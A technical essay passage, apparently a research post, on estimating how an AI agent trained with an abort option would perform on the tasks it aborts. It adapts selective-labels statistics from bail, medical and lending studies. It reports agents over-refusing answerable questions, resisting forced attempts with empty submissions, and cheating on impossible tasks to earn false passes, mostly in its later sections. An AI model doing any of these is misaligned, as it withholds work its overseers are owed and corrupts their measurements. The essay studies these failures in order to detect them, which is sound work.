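The records can therefore justify more aborting but not less. If the agent passes 5% of its attempts at some kind of task and the abort reward is 0.2, the trainer can conclude that the agent should stop attempting those tasks. But the success rate on a set of aborted tasks could always be zero, so a trainer who plans for the worst case will never tell the agent to start attempting them.

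Outside knowledge can narrow the range. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studies 54,746 younger women in a British health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. From these figures alone, the rate among the other women could be anything from 0 to 100%. But the overall rate is about 2% according to public statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested. In the same way, a trainer who had just measured a 62% success rate for the agent without an abort option could work out that it would pass 60 of the 300 aborted tasks. The trainer wouldn't know which 60, and the figure would go out of date as training changed the model.

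### Weighting the attempts

The trainer can get a single estimate by assuming that aborted tasks resemble attempted ones with the same features. Suppose the 1,000 tasks fall into two recognizable kinds.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600 | 400 |
| Attempted | 600 | 100 |
| Passed | 540 | 20 |
| Attempt probability | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose also that chance alone determines which hard tasks the agent attempts. Each attempted hard task then represents four hard tasks, so its result should count four times. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and its estimate of the success rate is

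(1/n) Σ DᵢYᵢ / e(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of tasks, Dᵢ is 1 if the agent attempted task i and 0 if it aborted, Yᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and e(xᵢ) is the propensity, the probability that the agent attempts a task with features xᵢ. In the example, the estimate is (540/1 + 20/0.25)/1,000 = 0.62, which is correct.

The estimate varies widely when attempt probabilities are small. If the agent attempted each hard task with a probability of 1%, each pass on a hard task would count 100 times and raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. The agent would have a 45% chance of passing no hard tasks, which would give an estimate of about 54%. One pass would give 64%, and two would give 74%.

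The doubly robust estimator adds a prediction m(x) of the agent's success on tasks with features x:

(1/n) Σ [m(xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)].

It starts from the average prediction for all tasks, including the aborted ones, and adjusts that average using the weighted prediction errors on the attempted ones. Suppose the trainer correctly predicts a success rate of 0.9 on easy tasks but predicts 0.3 on hard tasks, which is too high. The average prediction is 0.66. The 100 attempts on hard tasks produced 20 passes instead of the expected 30. Dividing the shortfall of 10 by the attempt rate of 0.25 gives 40, and subtracting 40 passes per 1,000 tasks brings the estimate back to 0.62. The table shows what happens when either input for the hard tasks is wrong.

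| Predicted success | Assumed attempt probability | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (right) | 0.25 (right) | 62% | 62% |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 0.25 (right) | 62% | 62% |
| 0.2 (right) | 0.50 (wrong) | 58% | 62% |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 0.50 (wrong) | 58% | 64% |

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct if either input is correct. Both methods still require that the features capture everything that affects both the agent's choice and its result (selection on observables), and that every kind of task has some chance of being attempted (overlap). Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use the same two conditions to measure exactly how much accuracy an algorithm must give up to treat two groups more equally. When they assume nothing about how the labels went missing, they derive a range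 of possible tradeoffs instead, and only for particular measures of accuracy and fairness.

There would be no overlap if, for example, 300 of the hard tasks involved a database and the agent always aborted these and attempted all the others. The attempt probabilities would then be 0 and 1. Weighting gives 560/1,000 = 56%, as if the agent would fail every database task. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n and gives 560/700 = 80%, as if the agent would do as well on database tasks as on the rest. The doubly robust estimate is 56% plus 0.3 times the predicted success rate on database tasks. Because the agent attempted no database tasks, there are no results to correct that prediction with, and the estimate can be anywhere between 56% and 86%, depending on what the trainer's model extrapolates from other tasks.

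De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that a lack of overlap is typical of selective labels. Experts withhold action on the cases they consider clearest, so those cases never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The researchers propose treating the experts' judgment as the true outcome wherever the chance of a label is below a small cutoff, and weighting the remaining cases.

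They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff learn what becomes of a case only if they investigate it. With a cutoff of 5%, the change made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff were seldom that certain to dismiss a call. The researchers then altered the labels so that confident dismissals were always correct. With the altered labels, a model trained only on investigated calls made serious errors on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated calls alone didn't reveal them. The proposed method corrected the errors.

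Applied to an agent that aborts tasks, the same method would record a failure for every kind of task the agent almost always aborts. Che and colleagues' collapsed model refused questions it could still answer when forced. A trainer who treated such refusals as expert judgment would add the agent's mistake to the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognize that consistent decisions can reflect a shared misconception, and they suggest also using their method to check whether a model disagrees with the experts where the experts are most confident. For an agent, such a disagreement would show which aborted tasks to investigate, but not whether the agent or the predictor is right.

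### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers to avoid guessing any missing outcome. For bail decisions, it works as follows:

1. Find judges who hear comparable cases because the assignment of cases is effectively random.
2. Take the cases of the most lenient judges. They released the most defendants, so their records contain the most outcomes.
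3. Rank the defendants they released by an algorithm's prediction of risk, and hypothetically jail the riskiest until the release rate matches that of stricter judges.
4. Compare the number of offenses among the remaining defendants with the number in the stricter judges' cases.

The algorithm only adds detentions to those the lenient judges ordered, so every outcome it needs is on record. But this means that if the most lenient judges release 83% of defendants, contraction can't evaluate a rule that releases 90%, or one that releases any of the 17% they jailed.

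*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison with records of 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. It compares judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. Under state law, judges are to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, and the study calls such a failure a crime. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% less crime. Starting from the lenient judges' releases, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 2.8 points more defendants, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more. Averaged over all four stricter groups, it needed 48.2% as many additional detentions as the judges did to match their reductions in crime.

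The stricter judges lost so much because they didn't choose the riskiest defendants to detain. All of the second group's extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

The comparison would be unfair to the stricter judges if the lenient ones were unusually good at spotting danger in the courtroom. The people the lenient judges released would then be safer than their files suggest, and a model trained on them would underestimate crime among people released by other judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the lenient judges' releases and found that its predictions closely matched the actual crime rates among people the stricter judges released.

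In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) report that an algorithm making all the decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates rely on more than contraction, because the algorithm would release some defendants whom judges jailed. The researchers assigned those defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. According to the working paper, 58.3% of the crime reduction and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing would remain under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have committed a crime if released. Most of the crime reduction comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

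### Outcomes that arrive another way

What happens to a patient later can sometimes make up for a missing test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital, where doctors had to decide whether to test patients for a blocked artery. Only a test can show a blockage, but patients with an undetected one tend to return with heart problems or die. The researchers trained a model on test results, used it to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors' decisions by what had happened to those groups.

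Doctors both overtested and undertested. Of the tests they ordered, 62% cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, although the average of $89,714 looked acceptable. Many high-risk patients got no test, and they suffered cardiac events over the next 30 days at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines. The researchers estimate that for every 100 patients tested, another 61 should have been tested but were not.

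A natural experiment supports this conclusion. Some shifts test more than others, and patients don't choose which shift is on duty. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average, but among those with a high predicted risk, more testing reduced deaths in the following year by 34.7%. A trainer who looked only at averages could similarly miss the effects of aborting less often, because fewer aborts can raise reward a lot on one kind of task and lower it as much on another, leaving the total unchanged.

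### An analogy: checkpoints in place of judges

By analogy with contraction, a trainer could compare versions of an agent that abort at different rates, such as checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or models trained with different random seeds. Suppose the trainer gives two checkpoints the same 1,000 tasks. The earlier one attempts 900, and the later one attempts 700 of those. The earlier checkpoint passed 50 of the 200 tasks that only it attempted. The trainer ranks the earlier checkpoint's 900 attempts by predicted success, drops the lowest 200, and finds only 20 passes among them. By this measure, the later checkpoint's 200 extra aborts lost 30 more passes than necessary. The outcomes of the 100 tasks that both checkpoints aborted remain unknown, as do those of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

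The analogy is weakest at one of the assumptions D'Amour lists, that the outcome depends on the decision but not on who made it. This is plausible for defendants, since whether they return to court probably doesn't depend on which judge released them. But whether an agent passes a task depends heavily on which checkpoint attempts it. The 50 passes show what the earlier checkpoint could do, but the later one may have improved by practicing other tasks or lost a skill it stopped using. Comparing the two on the 700 tasks both attempted would show how their abilities differ there, but those are the tasks the later checkpoint kept practicing.

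Models trained with different seeds for the same number of steps are probably closer in ability, but they may all abort the same tasks. In Che and colleagues' experiment, all three repetitions with the smaller model collapsed, so none could have served as the lenient judge. The starting model, before the trainer introduces an abort reward, usually attempts nearly every task. Bottman and Oblomkov used the starting model this way to separate improvement from selection.

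D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about two groups of decision-makers who handle randomly assigned cases. Suppose one group of loan officers approves 70% of applicants, and of all its applicants, 56% get a loan and repay it while 14% get one and default. The other group approves 80%, with 50% repaying and 30% defaulting. The first group's records show that at least 56% of applicants would repay, and the second group's show that at least 30% would default, so the share who would repay is between 56% and 70%. The second group's records alone would give a range of 50% to 70%.

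The range can't shrink further without more assumptions, because nobody knows which of one group's applicants the other group would have approved. A trainer, however, can give every task to both agents and see which tasks both attempt. If the two agents are equally able, only the tasks that both abort remain uncertain.

### Reasons that the record omits

Any estimate that fills in outcomes from similar cases can fail if the decision-maker had information that the analyst lacks. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo. If judges jail every young defendant who has one, and the file doesn't mention tattoos, the released young defendants will all lack them. An analyst who uses their behavior to predict that of the jailed ones will underestimate the danger of releasing the jailed defendants.

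Mullainathan and Obermeyer measured such an effect. Their main model didn't use electrocardiograms because only some patients had one. When they added the electrocardiograms for those patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested. The doctors could see the electrocardiograms, so they probably had good reasons for some decisions that looked like mistakes based on the main model's predictions.

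An agent can gain such information during a run. In an earlier example, a first look at the code revealed either a workable approach with a 30% chance of passing or a dead end, each with probability one half. If the agent aborts at every dead end, it completes half its runs and passes 30% of those. A trainer who knows only the task's features and its attempt probability of 0.5 will estimate a success rate of 0.15/0.5 = 30%. If the agent completed every run, it would pass only 15%. A doubly robust estimate has the same error when the trainer fits its prediction to the completed runs, because those runs pass 30% of the time.

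Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption of no hidden reasons with a limit on how much they matter. Let μ₁(x) be the success rate among attempted tasks with features x, π₀(x) the share of such tasks that the agent aborts, and δ(x) the difference between the success rates of aborted and attempted ones. The success rate for all tasks with these features is then

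μ₁(x) + π₀(x)δ(x).

The analyst chooses the smallest and largest plausible values of δ(x) to get a range for the overall success rate. In the example with 400 hard tasks, the agent aborted 300 and passed 20% of the ones it attempted. If its success rate on the aborted tasks would have been between 0 and 15 points lower than on the attempted ones, it would have passed between 15 and 60 of them. Its overall success rate is then between 57.5% and 62%, a much narrower range than 56% to 86%. If the success rate on the aborted tasks could also be up to 15 points higher, the upper limit rises to 66.5%.

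The analyst can also calculate how strong the hidden reasons must be to overturn a conclusion. With an abort reward of 0.1, aborting the hard tasks looks like a mistake, because the agent passes 20% of those it attempts. The conclusion fails only if the agent's success rate on the aborted ones would be more than 10 percentage points lower. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold the breakdown level. They calculated one for a credit score at a large Australian bank. The score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes if one ignored hidden reasons.

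Rambachan and colleagues show that the limits on δ(x) can be set without guessing, using a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as default on another loan, or the random assignment of decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also cites studies that use the assignment of judges as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether an outcome appears in the records but not the outcome itself. For agents, a related outcome might be the number of tests that already passed when the agent aborted, or another model's result on the same task. But the framework assumes overlap. If the agent never attempts database tasks, μ₁(x) is undefined for them, and a limit on the difference from it is meaningless.

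### Retraining on the selected results

Errors in these estimates can grow if the trainer fits a predictor of success, lets the agent attempt only tasks that score well, and then refits the predictor to the results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this loop for decisions such as lending. Performative prediction deals with models whose use changes the population they describe, for example because applicants adapt to a lender's criteria. Earlier work showed that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the lender sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that retraining can fail to settle if the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, even when the population never changes.

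Their proof uses a population in which everyone would repay. One tenth of applicants have the feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model's predicted probability of repayment is σ(θx), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and the single parameter θ is between 0 and some maximum B. The lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

With every outcome available, the best value is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. This is a poor prediction, but any higher value would do worse on the 90% of applicants with x = −1. If θ starts above 0, however, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, as far as possible from the value that complete data would produce. With B = 5, the model then gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, and the lender keeps rejecting them.

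Valdrighi and colleagues designed this example to be extreme. The damage comes from sharing one parameter across all kinds of applicants. A model with a separate parameter for each kind would keep its old estimate for those it rejected. Sharing parameters also causes the collapse Che and colleagues describe, but their model was failing on hard questions, whereas here every accepted applicant repays. Valdrighi and colleagues' result concerns a predictor refitted to labeled cases, so it applies more directly to a trainer's model of what the agent can do than to the agent's own gradient updates.

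Their remedy keeps the rejected cases in the training data. For each one, the lender specifies a range [l, u] that contains the chance of repayment, and training minimizes an upper limit on the loss over that range. For a logistic model with a linear score, one round of this training stays within

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

of the model that complete data would give. Here O is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones, R is the largest size of the feature vector, and γ measures how sharply curved the loss is. If the lender rejects 30% of cases and knows nothing about them, every range is [0, 1] and the limit is 0.3R/γ. Ranges with a width of 0.2 reduce it to 0.06R/γ.

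Past acceptances can narrow the range for the chance of repayment if that chance changes only gradually as the model changes. In a simulated lending problem, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. A trainer could use an agent's old attempts in the same way, but would have to widen the ranges as training changed the agent's ability. A kind of task the agent had never attempted would start with a range of [0, 1].

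### Attempt probabilities that a trainer can measure

D'Amour notes that a program can be run on past cases and that its inputs are usually known, whereas a loan officer can't decide an old case again under the original conditions. A trainer can restart an agent on the same task a hundred times and count how often it attempts the task rather than aborting. If aborting is a single symbol, as in Che and colleagues' experiments, the trainer can read its probability directly. The trainer then doesn't need a statistical model to estimate the propensity e(x), and gets a value for an individual task instead of a whole category.

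Complete logs also reduce the problem of hidden reasons. A language-model agent bases its choices on the text of its run so far, which includes its instructions, the files it opened, the test results and its own reasoning. If two runs of the same model version have identical text up to some point, only the random draw of the next word can make one abort there and the other continue. A trainer who keeps all of this text and the model version can therefore weight each completed run by the inverse of its probability of getting past every opportunity to abort. For an agent with a 3% chance of aborting at each of 80 steps, this weight is about 11.

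In the example with the dead end, the completed runs had all found the workable approach. The agent always continues after finding it, so each of these runs has a weight of 1, and the estimate falls from 30% to the correct 15%. But this counts every aborted run as a failure, which is correct only because a dead end has no chance of success. We couldn't check this from the records, because the agent never continues from a dead end.

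Resampling can't make up for this lack of overlap. If an agent aborts all 100 repeated runs of a task, the trainer can be 95% confident that the agent attempts the task less than 3% of the time, but still has no result from which to estimate how often those attempts would succeed.

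## Forced attempts on a random subset of tasks

A trainer can't tell from records alone how an agent would do on tasks it never attempts, but can make it attempt some of them. If the trainer picks these tasks at random, they are a fair sample of all the tasks the agent aborts, even in respects that nobody recorded.

### Blocking an abort

The procedure requires only a small change to the program that runs the tasks:

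1. At the start of each run, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and hides it from the agent.
2. If the agent works to the end without aborting, the number has no effect.
3. If the agent aborts and the number is above 0.02, the run ends as usual and the agent collects the abort reward.
4. If the agent aborts and the number is 0.02 or less, the program refuses the abort. The agent has to keep working until it submits something or runs out of steps, and the program checks the result.
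5. The program records the forcing share (here 2%), the model version, the text of the run up to the abort, and the result.

A single random draw has to cover the whole run, because the agent may try to abort again at the next step. With a new draw each time, the second attempt to abort would succeed 98% of the time. The forcing share can differ between kinds of task, as long as the program records the share used for each.

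A simpler design removes the abort option from 2% of all tasks in advance. However, if the agent aborts 30% of tasks, 70% of these runs go to tasks it would have attempted anyway.

Forcing an attempt takes more care when the agent aborts in the middle of a run. The agent may already have edited several files and started a server, and it needs the same files, processes and conversation to continue. These are all still in place if the program rejects the abort immediately. A trainer who wants to choose later which tasks to force has to save a snapshot of the environment at every abort, and the snapshot can't preserve anything outside the machine, such as a live website.

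Restarting the task measures how often the agent can pass it, but doesn't show whether the agent aborted at the right moment. In the earlier example, half of all runs reach a dead end after a first look at the code. Forced continuations from those dead ends would all fail, which would confirm that the agent was right to abort there, but fresh runs without an abort option would pass 15% of the time.

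### How many attempts, and at what cost

Suppose an agent has aborted 10,000 tasks and the trainer forces attempts on a random 2% of them, or 200 tasks. If the agent would pass 10% of the aborted tasks, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2 percentage points, so the trainer can expect an estimate between roughly 6% and 14%. If none of the 200 attempts passes, the trainer can be 95% confident that the pass rate is below about 1.5%.

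| Share forced | Attempts | Standard error if 10% would pass | 95% upper bound if none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 4.2 points | 5.8% |
| 2% | 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.3% |

Precision depends on the number of forced attempts, so a small collection of tasks needs a larger share of them. In the earlier example, the agent aborted 300 of 1,000 tasks, so forcing 2% would yield only six attempts. Forcing 20% would yield 60, of which about 12 should pass. That would put the agent's overall success rate at 62%, give or take 3 points, compared with a range of 56% to 86% from the records alone.

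A good overall estimate can still miss a rare kind of task. If database tasks make up 1% of the 10,000 aborts, the trainer can expect only two forced attempts on them. Even if the agent would pass half of all database tasks, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no database passes. A trainer who cares about database tasks should force a larger share of them.

Forcing attempts loses little reward. With an abort reward of 0.2, the 10,000 aborts would earn 2,000. If 10% of the 200 forced attempts pass, they earn about 20 instead of 40, which lowers the total by 1%. If the agent would pass more than 20% of the aborted tasks, forcing raises the total.

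Computing time matters more. Suppose the agent usually aborts after 5 steps and a completed run takes 80. Forcing 200 attempts then adds 200 × 75 = 15,000 steps. If the agent also completed 20,000 other runs, which took 1.6 million steps, the forced attempts add less than 1% to the total. Forcing all 10,000 aborted tasks would add about 45%.

Forced attempts give much more information about the average task than about any single task. Even if only half of the aborted tasks are solvable and the agent passes the solvable ones 20% of the time, a task still has a 44% chance of being solvable after one failed attempt and a 14% chance after eight. A trainer who discarded every task on which a forced attempt failed would throw away many solvable ones.

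Spreading the attempts over as many tasks as possible gives the best estimate of the average pass rate. But single attempts can't distinguish an agent with a 10% chance of passing every aborted task from one that is certain to pass a tenth of them and fail the rest. Two attempts on each of 100 tasks can, because the first agent would pass both attempts on about one task and the second on about ten. Showing that a particular task is above the threshold takes far more attempts per task, such as the 256 forced answers per question in Che and colleagues' experiment.

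### Estimating success and correcting a predictor

The least demanding use of forced attempts is to estimate how often the agent would pass the tasks it aborts. The trainer only has to select tasks at random, know what shares of them were forced, and check the results reliably, without training the model on them. The estimate applies to the model version that made the attempts, so the trainer has to make a new one as the model changes.

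Lenders have done something similar by approving some applicants at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied small loans in Spain from Monedo, a financial technology company. Their data cover 59,593 applications, including 1,967 that the company approved at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), which reports the same application counts, explains that these customers received loans without any scoring. Customers fell at least three months behind on 66% of the random loans, compared with 39% of the loans the company had approved in the normal way.

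The two figures also imply a default rate for the applicants whom the company would normally reject. It historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random borrowers are typical of all applicants, between 73% and 84% of the rejected ones would have defaulted. The company was therefore right to consider them riskier, but a sizable minority would have repaid. (The dataset itself contains more than twice as many accepted as rejected applications. At that acceptance rate, the rejected applicants would need a default rate above 100%, so the dataset probably includes only some of them.)

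Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to check statistical corrections like those in the previous section against real outcomes. Using only the normally accepted loans, they estimated how well a credit model would perform on all applicants, then compared the estimates with its performance on the random loans. The model's actual AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, was about 0.80. Estimates that ignored rejected applicants were typically off by 0.12, and weighting the accepted loans didn't help. An adapted doubly robust estimator predicted the default rate among approved applicants less accurately than ignoring the rejected ones did, with a typical error of 0.117 compared with 0.036. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from 2,409 features and to the changes they had to make to fit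 the method to lending.

The paper's own method did best, with typical errors of 0.011 for the AUC and 0.013 for the default rate. It fills in the missing outcomes using the lender's existing risk scores. Without the random loans, a lender couldn't have known which method to trust, and neither could a trainer without forced attempts.

A trainer can also use forced attempts to correct a model that predicts success from a task's features, but this takes more data. If the model gives aborted tasks a 3% chance on average and 20 of 200 forced attempts pass, its predictions are too low overall. But 20 passes are too few to show which of many features matter. The trainer also has to leave some forced attempts out of the fitting to test the corrected model. Kozodoi and colleagues kept all their random loans for testing. They estimate that better evaluation would raise profit by $29.27 per loan, about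 ten times the $2.97 from better training of the credit model, though both figures depend on assumed loan sizes and losses.

An experiment in South Africa shows what can go wrong when someone else has to carry out the random decisions. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a lender that charged about 200% a year on four-month loans. Loan officers divided the applicants they had rejected into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected marginal applicants for the officers to approve, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest. The marginal loans appear to have been profitable, although much less so than ordinary ones, so the lender had been too strict, as its senior managers suspected.

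When instructed to approve a loan, the officers did so only 53% of the time, because their pay depended partly on how well loans performed. A forced agent can similarly resist by submitting an empty answer. Suppose it does so in 94 of 200 forced attempts, works on the other 106 and passes 12. Its success rate is 6% over all forced attempts and 11% over those it worked on. The 6% figure understates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks it skipped, but the 11% figure may overstate it, because the agent probably chose to work on the more promising tasks.

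The experiment also couldn't show what would have happened to the 705 hopeless cases, since they had no chance of approval. Similarly, a trainer can save computing time by forcing attempts only on borderline aborted tasks, but then learns nothing about the aborted tasks that the agent, or a predictor, considered hopeless.

### Training the agent on the results

The trainer may also want the agent to change its behavior in response to forced attempts. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for decisions such as lending and parole, and proved that a decision-maker that uses a hard cutoff and starts out too strict can stay that way however often it retrains. This happens when the learning method changes the rule only in response to errors. If the accepted cases contain no errors, the rule doesn't change, and everyone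 it rejected before is still rejected.

They illustrated a related problem with simulated credit scores. A bank that needed 70% of its loans repaid first lent only to applicants above a cutoff score, then fitted a model to the results. When that cutoff was 650 or higher, the model led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the bank collected.

Their remedy is an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. One version accepts everyone the model favors and accepts the others with a probability that falls as their score gets worse. A strict cutoff did slightly better at first on records of criminal offenders from Florida, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After 100 of the 200 rounds, they were also ahead in total reward, even counting what they had lost by exploring. This test treated the Florida records as complete, although the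 researchers think selective labels probably affected them too.

Wei objects that the method ignores the losses from exploring when it decides how much to explore. Its definition of exploring is also too weak for language models, because any attempt probability above zero satisfies it. Che and colleagues' collapsed model formally qualifies, but its probability of answering was at most 0.00002, or about one question in 50,000. Forced attempts set a minimum attempt rate that doesn't fall when the model's own attempt probability does.

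In off-policy learning, a policy learns from decisions made under a different policy and has to correct for the difference. Kilbertus and colleagues divide each accepted case's contribution to the update by the probability that the old policy would accept it, and they warn that the updates become very noisy when this probability is small. Forcing attempts on a random 2% of tasks keeps the probability at 2% or higher, so no result is weighted more than 50 times.

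For an agent, the mismatch lies in the decision to continue. The agent chose to abort, and the trainer overruled it. Let π be the agent's own attempt probability and f the forcing share. The probability that a run ends in an attempt is then

b = π + (1 − π)f.

If the agent attempts the earlier task (success rate 0.9, abort reward 0.2) 0.1% of the time, setting f = 0.02 makes b about 2.1%. The chance that a group of eight runs contains at least one attempt then rises from 0.8% to about 16%.

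The standard correction multiplies each attempt's contribution by π/b, here about 0.048. This makes the average update exactly the same as without forcing, π(1 − π)(p − a), which is tiny because π is tiny. The correction makes the update less noisy but no larger. Discarding uninformative groups has the same limitation.

If the trainer leaves out the correction and treats forced attempts as the agent's own, the average update becomes about b(1 − b)(p − a), roughly 21 times as large in this example. By the earlier calculation, the agent would need about 230 updates instead of 1,450 to return to attempting the task half the time. The average update no longer follows the gradient of the agent's expected reward, but for a single decision it still makes attempting more likely whenever p exceeds a.

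Uncorrected updates can do harm when many tasks share the abort decision. In the earlier mixture of 80% hard tasks and 20% easy ones, most forced attempts are on hard tasks and fail. Because the abort reward exceeds the average success rate, these failures push the shared decision further toward aborting. But the updates also no longer shrink as the agent makes fewer attempts of its own, so it can keep learning to tell easy tasks from hard ones. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Che and colleagues didn't test this, since they used forced answers only to measure what the model could do.

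The usual division by the group's standard deviation also causes a problem when a group contains only one attempt, because training then favors attempting only if the success rate is above one half. On the earlier task, with a success rate of 0.4, a single forced attempt per group would on average teach the agent to abort even more.

A trainer can avoid both problems by blocking aborts in the whole group and updating only on the work that follows the block. The update then compares forced attempts with one another, so it can make the agent better at the task without affecting the decision to abort. If the agent's success rate rises above the abort reward, the agent still has to learn to stop aborting in a later update.

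### How often forcing pays

The model will fail many aborted tasks every time the trainer forces an attempt. The best available evidence comes from training systems that skip tasks from which the model learned nothing. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and no abort option. They tracked uninformative problems, meaning those on which every run in a group received the same reward. In a typical pass through the data, more than 90% of these problems had also been uninformative in an earlier pass. But about 20% of problems that had once been uninformative later produced a mix of passes and failures.

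Their system, GRESO, therefore skips such problems often but not always. If a problem's last z groups were all uninformative, GRESO includes it with probability qᶻ, where q is a base rate. With q = 0.5, it includes a problem half the time after one uninformative group and about 3% of the time after five. It keeps separate base rates for problems the model always solved and problems it always failed, and adjusts both during training. The rate for failed problems fell at first, then rose as the model improved and became able to solve more of them. In one comparison, GRESO cut the number of runs from 13.1 million to 6.3 million compared with a system that ran every problem and discarded the uninformative groups. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 57.5% and 57.8%.

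If aborted tasks behave similarly, a model that fails a forced attempt at a task will probably fail again soon, so the trainer should retry the task less and less often but not drop it for good, because the model will succeed at some failed tasks as it improves. The 20% figure is only a rough guide, since it also includes problems that had been too easy.

GRESO would lose even more feedback if the agent could abort. If the agent aborts all eight runs of a task, their rewards are identical, so GRESO would classify the task as uninformative and present it less often. Presenting the task again wouldn't help if the agent aborted it again. To adapt GRESO's rule, a trainer would have to count failed attempts instead of uninformative groups, and block the abort whenever a task was selected.

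The trainer can also adjust the forcing share based on the results. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, use a rule from the apple-tasting literature to decide when to check a label that a classifier marks as safe. They check it with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of results so far and m is the number of mistakes among them. Applied to aborts, 2,500 results with no mistaken aborts would give a forcing share of 2%, while 24 mistakes would raise it to 10%. Brantley and colleagues keep a separate count for each type of label, and a trainer could do the same for each kind of task.

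Helping the agent can also make forced attempts more useful. *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) first gives every problem a few runs, then assigns the rest to problems whose average reward is still uncertain or that have had few runs. If every run on a problem has failed, it adds solutions to similar problems, which the model itself found during training, to the prompt. With these solutions, the model solved 15% to 20% of the problems on which it had previously failed every time.

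Such help would suit a trainer who wants to find out whether an aborted task is solvable or to get successful runs to train on, but it would spoil an estimate of p, the agent's chance of passing without help. Aborts can also mislead XRPO's measure of uncertainty. If every run on a task earns the same abort reward, the rewards don't vary, so the task appears to have no uncertainty left. Only XRPO's bonus for tasks with few runs would then direct more runs to it.

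### Can't the trainer just rerun the task?

A trainer can rerun an aborted coding task at any time with the abort option disabled, whereas a judge can't go back and release a defendant who was jailed last spring. On this view, the trainer can still get the missing result by paying for another run.

The objection is largely right about measurement. A trainer who saves a copy of the model and its environment can run tests on them months later, and some trainers will prefer testing on 200 random tasks at regular intervals to blocking aborts during training. Those tests are also forced attempts, and the trainer still has to choose which tasks to rerun and pay for the computing time.

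Timing matters more for training. Che and colleagues' models stopped answering within ten updates, so a test every hundred updates would have found the damage only after it was done. The trainer could then go back to an earlier copy of the model, but would lose the training done since then. A later version of the model might also do better or worse on the same task, so the trainer can't tell from its result whether the original abort was a mistake.

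### False passes and honest reports

A more serious problem is that some aborted tasks have no legitimate solution. Forcing an agent to attempt them encourages it to cheat, and a successful cheat makes the task look solvable. If all 10,000 aborted tasks are impossible and the agent gets a false pass on 5% of the 200 it is forced to attempt, the trainer sees about ten passes and could wrongly estimate that the agent can solve 500 of the aborted tasks.

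The false-pass rate could be much higher than 5%. A forced attempt removes the agent's option to abort, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the impossible repository tasks in *ImpossibleBench* when it had no such option. At that rate, 200 attempts would produce 108 false passes. Newer models may cheat less, but the trainer would have to measure that.

The trainer can do so by mixing in tasks deliberately made impossible. Suppose half of the 200 forced tasks are naturally broken, and the agent passes 20% of the working tasks and falsely passes 5% of the broken ones. The trainer then sees 20 real passes and 5 false ones, a pass rate of 12.5%. If the agent also passes 5% of the planted tasks, the trainer can subtract that and conclude that the real pass rate is at least 7.5%. The true figure is 10%. This works only if the agent cheats on planted tasks about as often as on naturally broken ones. The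 trainer can also have people read the 25 passing runs, which is far less work than inspecting 10,000 aborted tasks.

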